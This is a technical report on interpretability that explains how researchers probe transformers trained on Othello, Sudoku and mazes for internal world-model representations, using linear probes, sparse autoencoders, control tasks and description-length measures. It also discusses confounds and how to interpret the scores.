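# Isolating world-model features in transformers: probing methods and their confounds

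## World models, features and probes: the background

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Language models are transformers trained on text, but transformers can also learn from chess games, routes through mazes, or anything else that people can write as a string. In several such cases, researchers have found that the network's internal numbers carry information about the situation the string describes, such as which squares of a board hold a black disc, even though the training data contained only moves. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, try to find the exact internal quantities that carry this information. Many quantities inside a network vary together, so a method can easily pick out one that only correlates with the property of interest.

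### Inside a transformer

The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, *Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D5 and E4 and white discs on D4 and E5.

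Suppose an Othello game opens F5, D6, C3. Black's F5 turns E5 black, White's D6 turns D5 white, and Black's C3 turns D4 black. White may now play D3, because D3 and D5 enclose the black disc on D4. The model's input is the three symbols F5, D6 and C3. Whether D3 is legal depends on the colour of the disc on D4, but D4 never appears in any transcript because the four central squares are filled before play begins.

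Each symbol is a token, and Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 of them, one per playable square. The model first replaces every token with a list of 512 numbers, a vector. Eight layers then update the vectors, and each layer has two parts. Its attention heads (eight per layer here) move information between positions: at the position of C3, a head assigns weights to F5, D6 and C3 itself, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions and adds the result to the vector at C3. Later tokens are out of reach. The other part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and maps the outcome back to 512 numbers. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes:

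h = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x′ = h + MLP(h)

Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it. Each token position therefore has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this the standard way to think about transformers, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable memory. After the eighth layer, a final linear map turns the vector at C3 into 60 scores, one for each possible next move, and D3 should have one of the high scores. In this report, "activation" means the vector the network computes at one layer and one token position, such as the 512 numbers at C3 after layer six.

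### What counts as a world model

There is no agreed definition of "world model", as *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* points out. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, the term usually means a component that predicts the consequences of actions. Interpretability researchers mostly mean something more modest, a representation of the current state. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) define a world model as a "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representation" of the entities, relations or processes in a system's environment. Their 2024 version used "causally efficacious", the more common phrase.

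A representation preserves structure if relations among the internal states mirror relations among the things they stand for. In Othello, the model might encode each square consistently, so that two boards that differ in one disc produce activations that differ in the part encoding that square. Because such correspondences can be trivially easy to find, the definition also requires causal efficacy, meaning that the model's success at its task must depend on the correspondence. The definition does not require planning, since a model could meet both conditions and still choose each move without looking ahead.

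Some definitions are weaker. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of transformers trained on several Othello-like games, defines a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Read literally, this definition doesn't require the transformer to use the representation, although the paper's experiments do test whether it does.

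Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a stricter, formal definition. They look for a simple function that maps the activations at an intermediate layer to a simplified state of the world. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same state directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if the state is not also easy to extract from the output, which rules out cases such as sentiment information in a network trained to classify sentiment. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output varies with it in the way the state predicts. Under this definition, accurate output alone does not show that a network has a world model, since a lookup table can play perfect tic-tac-toe.

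### Decoding, encoding and use

Take the property "D4 holds a black disc". A researcher might claim any of three things about it:

- **Decoding:** some procedure can predict the property from the activations.
- **Encoding:** a particular direction or unit in the network represents the property.
- **Use:** the model relies on that direction or unit when it computes its next move.

Decoding is the easiest to show and the least informative. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the same point with an activation vector that has two parts, only one of which the later layers use. If the information about square D4 is in the other part, a probe will find it, but deleting it will not change the model's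 moves.

Decoding a property also doesn't establish which variable a unit encodes. In the opening above, D4 turned black when Black played C3. If D4 is black mostly after C3 in the researcher's sample of games, a unit that responds to the token C3 will look like it detects whether D4 is black, even though it encodes a move rather than the state of the board. The move is a confound, a variable that correlates with the property and can produce the same result in its place. Researchers can detect the confound only with games in which C3 was played but D4 is not black, or D4 is black but C3 was not played.

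To show that a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose one direction encodes the disc on D4. Switching the encoded colour from black to white should remove D3 from the predicted moves, since White would then trap nothing by playing there. Philosophers add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong, and Millière and Buckner derive a further test from this. When the model makes a mistake, the activation should encode the wrong value of the property, and correcting that value should correct the output. If Othello-GPT failed to predict D3 after F5, D6, C3, a researcher would check whether the activation encoded D4 as white or empty.

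### Linear probes

The usual tool for decoding is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations:

P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, f = 1 means that the property holds, w is a list of weights (512 for Othello-GPT), w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the total, w·x + b, into a probability, so totals of −2, 0 and 2 give 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. The researcher runs the model on many games, labels each activation by replaying the moves, fits w and b to the labels, and scores the probe on games not used for fitting. A square that can be black, white or empty needs three weight vectors, one per outcome. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer of neurons between the activation and the output.

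An activation may contain only a record of the moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from that record. The probe's success would then reflect its own computation rather than the model's. Linear probes are used because they compute only a weighted sum of the activation's values and so are much less able to do this, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that even linear maps are fairly powerful when activations have many dimensions.

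A linear probe also gives a candidate for the direction in activation space that encodes the property, because moving x along w raises the predicted probability. But w can reflect confounds, since fitting selects whatever weights best predict the label. The researcher must also decide in advance which property to look for, and the natural description may be the wrong one. Millière and Buckner recount that the board in Othello-GPT became linearly readable once researchers labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

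### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input or world that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A chess model studied in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) shows why directions might have to overlap. Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 properties of the form "a white knight is on F3". The model's activations have 512 dimensions, so 768 mutually perpendicular directions cannot fit. But at most 32 of these properties hold at once, because a chessboard never has more than 32 pieces.

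That sparsity makes overlap tolerable. Suppose three features lie in a plane, each a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the truth exactly. If two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both are recovered at half strength. Interference grows with the number of features active at the same time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) stresses that superposition is a property of a whole layer, not of any one neuron. Inspecting neurons one by one may therefore miss the features.

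A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, separate network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large set. In the standard version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, with z for the vector of units, it computes:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The units in z are the latents, x̂ is the reconstruction, and each column of W_d is the direction that one latent adds to it. Training minimises the average over many activations of

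‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The columns of W_d are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_d, without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also makes active latents smaller than the best reconstruction would need, which several later designs try to correct. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs with 2,048 latents, four times the number of dimensions in the activation. On average, about 21 latents were active in one model and 28 in the other.

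The main advantage of an SAE over a probe is that it needs no list of properties. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand what a latent encodes, or whether it encodes anything of interest. The loss does not refer to boards, and Karvonen and colleagues found latents for pieces on particular squares but also many that tracked surface matters such as the presence of certain tokens. Many papers call latents "features". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that others avoid the word because it is ambiguous. The distinction between latents and features matters in practice because two latents may encode a property together, in a compositional code, as in one of the two maze models.

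A transcoder has the same sparse design but imitates an MLP layer, taking the layer's input and reproducing its output (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are imperfect copies of single neurons.

### Why researchers use board games and mazes

The rules of a board game determine which properties a model ought to represent, so researchers can check a probe or a latent against them. The model sees only the moves, but a short program can replay them and return the exact position after each one, which gives a correct label for every activation. Ordinary text doesn't allow this check because no one can list the properties that a model ought to represent.

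Researchers also control the training data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves to train Othello-GPT. To test whether it had just memorised sequences, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C4, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. On test games covering all openings, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, against 0.01% for the original, so memorised sequences cannot explain the performance. Chawla and colleagues change the rules so that the same moves lead to different boards. This separates the record of moves from the state of the board, whereas in ordinary Othello the moves determine the board.

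The transformers that Spies and colleagues studied receive a shuffled list of connections between neighbouring maze cells, then a start and a target, and must write out the path. They never receive a map, but every connection is in the input, which makes mazes different from board games. It is therefore no surprise if a probe can decode connections somewhere in the network. Probing the semicolon that follows each connection in the list is more informative. This token is always the same, so any information there about a specific connection must have come from other positions.

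Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties the researchers thought to list. A method that works on Othello also may not work on a language model, where the "world" is vastly larger and, as Millière and Buckner note, a model may perform well using shallow shortcuts before it needs a world model.

### Three scores

**F1** scores a yes-or-no detector. Suppose D4 is black in 100 of 1,000 positions, and a latent is active in 80 positions, 60 of which have D4 black. Its precision (the share of its activations that are correct) is 60/80 = 0.75, and its recall (the share of black-D4 positions where it is active) is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. The score depends on how common the property is. A detector that always outputs yes gets 0.18 in this example, but it would get 0.95 if D4 were black in 900 of the 1,000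 positions.

**AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It measures ranking, so it needs no threshold. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

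**R²** scores predictions of numbers, such as how active a neuron is. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. If the true values are 2, 4 and 6 and the predictions are 2, 5 and 6, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared deviations to 8, so R² is 0.875. Predicting the mean every time gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative score.

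## Probes trained on known board and puzzle states

Researchers can train a probe on any property of a board or puzzle, but they must specify that property in advance. Linear probes on Othello-GPT and a later Sudoku model did poorly on the first property researchers tried, but almost perfectly on a different description of the same position.

### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares at each layer of Othello-GPT. Each probe took the activation at the latest move and predicted whether its square was black, white or empty. The researchers trained the probes on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

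Linear probes performed poorly, with a lowest error of 20.4% after layer 3, compared with 27.6% at the same layer of an untrained network with random weights. Nonlinear probes did far better, with error falling from 11.3% after layer 1 to 1.7% after layer 7, compared with 26.2% after layer 7 of the untrained network. For a copy of the model trained on only about 140,000 championship games, the lowest nonlinear probe error was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board and that the representation appears to be fundamentally nonlinear.

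The linear probes were probably detecting whether a square was occupied and very little about its colour. Outside the centre, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the input, so a weighted sum can easily recover occupancy. Roughly half of all squares are empty over the course of a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would have an error of about 25%. The linear probes' error was not much lower.

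### Whose disc it is

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On 1,000 held-out games, linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, while those for mine, yours and empty reached 99% by layer 4 and peaked at 99.6%.

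Labels for a disc's colour and labels for whether it belongs to the player to move change at different times. In the Othello opening F5, D6, C3, the disc on E5 turns black on the first move and stays black. After F5 it is White's turn, so the disc on E5 belongs to the opponent. After D6 it belongs to the player to move, and after C3 to the opponent again. If the model encodes ownership relative to the player to move, the value for E5 changes sign at every move while the colour stays the same.

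No linear probe can undo this, even if the activation also contains whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. If m and t lie along two separate directions, a linear probe computes am + et + b, and this total has to be positive for black and negative for white:

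- m = 1, t = 1 (black): a + e + b > 0
- m = −1, t = −1 (black): −a − e + b > 0
- m = 1, t = −1 (white): a − e + b < 0
- m = −1, t = 1 (white): −a + e + b < 0

Adding the two lines for black gives b > 0, and adding the two for white gives b < 0, so no weights satisfy both. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem. A hidden layer with two neurons solves it, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) is 2 for black and 0 for white. Nanda suspects in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the nonlinear probes did something like this, reading two linear features and combining them. If so, the information was in the model, but the probe did the last step of computing "black" and "white".

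Nanda's experiments support the explanation. He trained one black/white probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were nearly opposite. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he swapped its black and white answers, though it made more errors in the corners.

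Players don't always alternate turns. A player with no legal move has to pass, and in some collections of games the move list omits passes, so the same colour moves twice in a row. Labels based on odd and even move numbers would then be wrong for the rest of the game. Replaying the game shows which player made each move.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes follow-up work that reproduced the main result. That work found a linear board representation even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and the representation was stronger in deeper models.

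### Seven language models compared without board labels

Comparing models with each other is one way to avoid choosing a label. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes can exploit spurious correlations and show little about how a model organizes information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With 2,000 games, error rates ranged from about 34% to 77%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made a model worse at Othello.

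Yuan and Søgaard then fitted linear maps from one model's final-layer activations to another's on the same games, using matched pairs of activations for some maps and no pairing for others. If the mapped activations point in nearly the same directions as the other model's, the two models have arranged the games in a similar way. Cosine similarities (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. The abstract reports "up to 99% accuracy" for the unpaired maps, but the highest similarity in the paper's table of results is 97.2%.

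These results are weaker evidence than the probes that the models represent a board, although Yuan and Søgaard consider them stronger, because two models that each kept only a record of the moves could also align well. The similarity scores come from models trained on 20,000 games, which still made many illegal predictions. The highest score, 97.2%, is for Bart and Mistral on random games, where their top predictions were illegal 31.7% and 34.4% of the time, so the two models did not share an accurate board combined with correct rules.

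### Sudoku: cells or constraints

Probing Othello square by square required only a change in how each square's contents were described, but in Sudoku the choice of unit also mattered. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. An empty cell's candidates are the digits missing from its row, column and box. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer that completely solved 94.21% of its test puzzles, and found that they could decode a cell's candidates from it.

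In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer with 576-dimensional activations on the written-out work of a Sudoku solver for 2.7 million puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell, except for a marker between the clues and the solver's placements. The placements include guesses the solver later takes back. On 150,000 held-out puzzles, the model filled 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of grids.

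At the marker, the model has read all the clues and made no placements. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes there on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280, using three descriptions of the grid:

| Property | Probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| If this cell is empty, is digit d a candidate? | 729 | 100% |
| Does digit d appear in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

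The probes for candidates and for rows, columns and boxes are scored by exact match, so a cell's candidates count as correct only if all nine digits are right. The digit probes levelled off at about 80% after layer 4. Candidate probes were perfect from layer 4 to layer 6. They got worse in the last layer, but the probes for rows, columns and boxes did not.

Probes can perfectly decode both the candidates for each cell and the contents of each row, column and box, so accuracy alone cannot show which description is closer to how the model represents the puzzle. The probes' directions are more informative. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the 81 candidate directions for a fixed digit at layer 6. The cosine similarity between two cells' directions was about 0.33 when the cells shared one structure (a row, column or box), about 0.65 when they shared two, such as a row and a box, and close to 0 when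 they shared none.

Simple arithmetic gives almost the same numbers. If the candidate direction for a cell is the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors, one each for its row, column and box (the sign doesn't matter here), the sum has length √3. Two cells that share one structure share one term, so the cosine between their directions is 1/(√3 × √3) = 1/3. If they share two, it is 2/3. We would have no reason to expect these values if the model stored candidates separately for each cell. The candidate probes seem to have worked because they added up features for rows, columns and boxes.

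### Why candidates are linear and filled digits are not

The rules of Sudoku explain the scores. Take the digit 7 and one empty cell. Let p_row, p_col and p_box be 1 if a 7 is already in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 otherwise. The digit is a candidate exactly when all three are 0, or equivalently when

p_row + p_col + p_box < 0.5

This is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, which is all that a linear probe computes. (One sentence in the paper has the rule backwards: a digit is ruled out when it is present in one of the structures, not when it is absent.)

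The same information does not determine which digit, if any, fills a cell. A 7 in a cell makes all three values 1, but they can also all be 1 if the cell is empty and there are 7s elsewhere in its row, column and box. Even the values for all 27 rows, columns and boxes are not enough. A grid whose only 7s are at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4 has the same 27 values as one whose only 7s are at row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. In both grids, the 7s are in rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the first two boxes, so no probe, linear or otherwise, could tell the grids apart from those values.

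A digit in a filled cell must be present in all three of the cell's structures, which rules out many alternatives and may account for much of the 80%. The low score means that a weighted sum of this activation can't fully recover the clues. The network can still access them, because they remain in the input, where attention heads can look them up. Someone who ran only the 81 digit probes might have concluded that the model represented the grid imprecisely.

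### From constraints to placements

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the model uses the row, column and box directions. They took 300 positions at the marker, each with the placement that came next, such as a 7 in one particular cell. They also ran the model on the position after that placement, where the 7 is present in the cell's row, column and box. At one layer, they then copied the values along the three relevant directions from the later run (x₂) into the earlier one (x₁):

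x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ·x₂ − ŵ·x₁)ŵ

The sum is over the three probe directions ŵ, each scaled to length 1. If the model uses these directions, it should stop predicting the 7, because the 7 now seems to be there already. It did at layer 4, where the score (logit) for that placement fell by 24.8 on average from a starting value of 16.8, and the top prediction changed in over 99% of cases. The new top prediction was a valid placement on the original grid 73% of the time.

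The 99% is less informative than it looks, because patching at the earliest layer also changed 98.7% of top predictions, even though the probes had not yet found a stable representation there. The size of the drop is better evidence, because it was 14.0 at the earliest layer and largest around layer 4, where the probes become perfect. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge using only one patching method, on one model and one kind of puzzle.

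Kniazev and Fijalkow also traced how the model uses the constraints. Some attention heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box or to three neighbouring columns or rows. These heads lower the scores of digits already present there and raise the scores of absent ones. The researchers replaced the output of one such head at a time with its average over other puzzles. For the three heads they tested, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the head's own region and fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere.

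The last step concerns cells with exactly one candidate, which Sudoku players call naked singles. Before the final MLP, the correct digit for such a cell already ranks first among the nine digits in 98.77% of cases. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the final MLP that are each active when one specific cell has a single candidate, and together they cover all 81 cells. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3.0, so it selects the cell and not the digit. On 1,000 boards with two naked singles, disabling the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct placement by 0.59. The score for the other naked single rose by only 0.66.

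### When a fixed threshold hides a stable representation

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the probes for rows, columns and boxes at the marker, then applied them unchanged to later steps of the solution. Exact-match accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up. Taken at face value, this also suggests that the model's representation of the puzzle fades during solving.

By contrast, AUC for probes from layers 4 to 7 stayed at about 1.0 throughout the solution. AUC measures only ranking, so a value this high means that positions where a digit was present still scored higher than positions where it was absent. The probe directions still separated the two cases, but the cutoff between them was in the wrong place.

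Suppose, for example, that a probe's total at the start is 2 when a digit is present and −2 when it is absent, with the cutoff at 0. If the totals later drift to 7 and 3, the probe will answer "present" every time, even though present digits still always rank above absent ones. This greatly lowers exact-match accuracy, because one wrong answer makes the whole set count as wrong.

Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the errors to the changing mix of cases. At the start most digits are absent from most structures, and near the end almost all are present, so the best cutoff moves while the probe's constant b stays fixed. The totals must also have shifted, because a change in the mix would have caused no errors if they had stayed on their original sides of the cutoff. Researchers who apply a probe outside its training conditions should therefore check its ranking, or refit its constant, before concluding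 that a representation has disappeared.

### Shared structure among the Othello directions

The Sudoku candidate directions were sums of simpler parts. Linear probes on Othello-GPT give 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states, and those could have parts in common too. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe to look for them. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state (mine, yours or empty), and a linear map M from the activation x to a small matrix B:

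B = M(x)

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

To read the state of D4, the probe multiplies the vector for D4 by B and compares the result with the vectors for the three states. It uses the same 64 square vectors and three state vectors for every combination of square and state. Lee and colleagues call B the binding matrix because it encodes which state goes with which square.

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, the tensor product probe was 99% accurate at layer 7, like the linear probes, but it has 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. For any one square and state, its score is still a weighted sum of the values in x, so it also implies a linear direction. Lee and colleagues computed these directions and found that they closely matched those of separately trained linear probes.

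That match means little if the square vectors have 64 numbers, since the probe can then store all 192 directions in another form, but it is more interesting for the compressed probes. Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps only the most important combinations of directions. At the same number of parameters, accuracy fell to 85%. The 192 directions therefore have specific regularities that generic compression cannot exploit.

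The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the model never received. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues measured how well the row and column distances between two squares predict the similarity of their vectors, and got an R² of 0.54. R² fell to 0.24 when they replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same real positions, and to 0.03 when they trained the probe on artificial positions in which every square had an independent random colour. So some of the geometry comes from the positions themselves, since neighbouring discs often change colour together, but it is stronger in the model's activations.

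The probe used by Lee and colleagues shows that a compact description fits the linear directions. A researcher has to know in advance which structure to build into the probe. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT multiplies vectors like those in the probe or has separate parts for squares and colours.

### Decoding illegal moves

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to decode whether the latest move had broken a rule, whereas the labels so far describe a position. They divided illegal moves in Othello into three types: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move legal only for the other player.

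Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation after layer 5, at the token for the move being classified. At each point they tested in a game, they kept all the earlier moves and varied only the next one, using either the legal move from the game or an illegal substitute. A probe therefore could not succeed by recognising the game or the stage it had reached. On held-out games, a probe that separated legal from illegal moves was 89% accurate, with an AUC of 0.94. A four-way probe that also identified the type of violation was 78% accurate. As a check, they compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, and the AUC was 0.49, close to chance.

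Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to identify, with an F1 of 0.64, even though occupancy is the easiest part of the board to decode. The training games contained no illegal moves, so training never rewarded the model for marking a move as illegal after it had been played. A model can therefore represent the board without clearly representing every violation of its rules.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activation moves from one token to the next:

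d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖₂

where z_t is the activation at move t. They compared each distance with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game, then compared the average over the steps from the suspect move onwards with the average over the steps before it. Unusually short steps indicated a violation. The AUC was about 0.68, or about 0.75 when they measured distances between the latents of one type of SAE. The overlap is large: at the cutoff they chose, 37% of legal moves in the comparison set also looked illegal. The detector also needs moves played after the suspect one, and in these tests those moves came from the original legal game and often made no sense on the altered board. It may be picking up the confusion that follows an illegal move as well as the move itself. Cao and colleagues leave open whether any of these signals affects the model's predictions.

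### Finding a better label

Nanda got the idea for the mine/yours labels while tracing individual neurons, when he noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colours on even moves. This pattern is hard to explain in terms of black and white but is a single condition in terms of mine and yours. In the Sudoku study, the regular cosines between candidate probes pointed to rows, columns and boxes. Holding a suspected variable fixed, as Nanda did by separating Black's turns from White's, is another easy check.

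Useful labels can describe the latest move instead of the current position. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict which discs the latest move had flipped, and reached an F1 of 0.97. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model and give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. A researcher would call this representation nonlinear when looking for distance but linear when looking for squared distance.

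A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence only about one label at one place in the network. Labeling Othello squares as black or white, or Sudoku cells by their digit, is an obvious choice for a person looking at the board, but either would have led researchers to underestimate what a linear probe could recover.

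## What a probe can read without a world model

A linear probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with a world model, just as it can fail because a researcher chose the wrong label, as happened with black and white discs in Othello. The probe may have memorised the answers, or the property may have been easy to read from the input. For example, a probe that seems to read a city's position may only be reading which country the city is in. Researchers test these explanations by comparing the probe with a baseline, usually by changing the labels or running the same probe on something that has no world model.

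### Random labels for the same words

Probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer, can tag words by part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with about 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of that accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from ELMo.

They built a control task, which has the same inputs and the same 45 possible labels as the real task but assigns the labels at random. Each word in the vocabulary draws one label and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" draws the label for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test data has that label. Nothing in English connects the words that share a random label, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

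selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity helped almost only with memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, is a popular way to constrain probes, but it did not increase selectivity, which was 4.1 with dropout and 4.5 without.

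Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy does not show that it represents parts of speech better.

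Random labels are an imperfect match for real ones because the control task gives each word a single label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best possible probe for the control task therefore only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe ran on a model with random weights. This means the control score depends on how easily a probe can identify each word from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity.

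High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds by memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a confound that the network itself encodes. In the earlier Othello example, a probe for "D4 is black" that reads only the move C3 could do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, therefore overstates what high selectivity shows when it says that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

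### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. With an ideal code, a label the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label predicted at 50% takes 1 bit and one predicted at 99% takes about 0.014 bits. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the message also has to include the information he needs to reconstruct it.

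In the online code, Alice and Bob train identical probes as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train a probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the procedure with growing batches. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to all the labels in the next one. The later batches take very few bits to encode if a few examples are enough to learn the rule, but each batch of unfamiliar words takes many bits if the probe has to memorise. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and uses fewer for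 weights whose exact values matter less.

The difference is clearest at ELMo's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. A nonlinear probe with two hidden layers was more accurate there on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. With the online code, however, the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones took 173. One layer up, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov repeated the input-layer comparison with ten probe sizes. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter description length for all ten.

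A researcher using description length doesn't have to search for a probe of the right size. A short code means the activations and the labels have a regular relationship that a probe can pick up quickly, but a confound can be just as regular as the property being probed.

### Untrained networks

Another approach keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. Such a network still mixes its inputs and passes along much of their information. For Othello-GPT, probes did clearly better on the trained network than on the random one.

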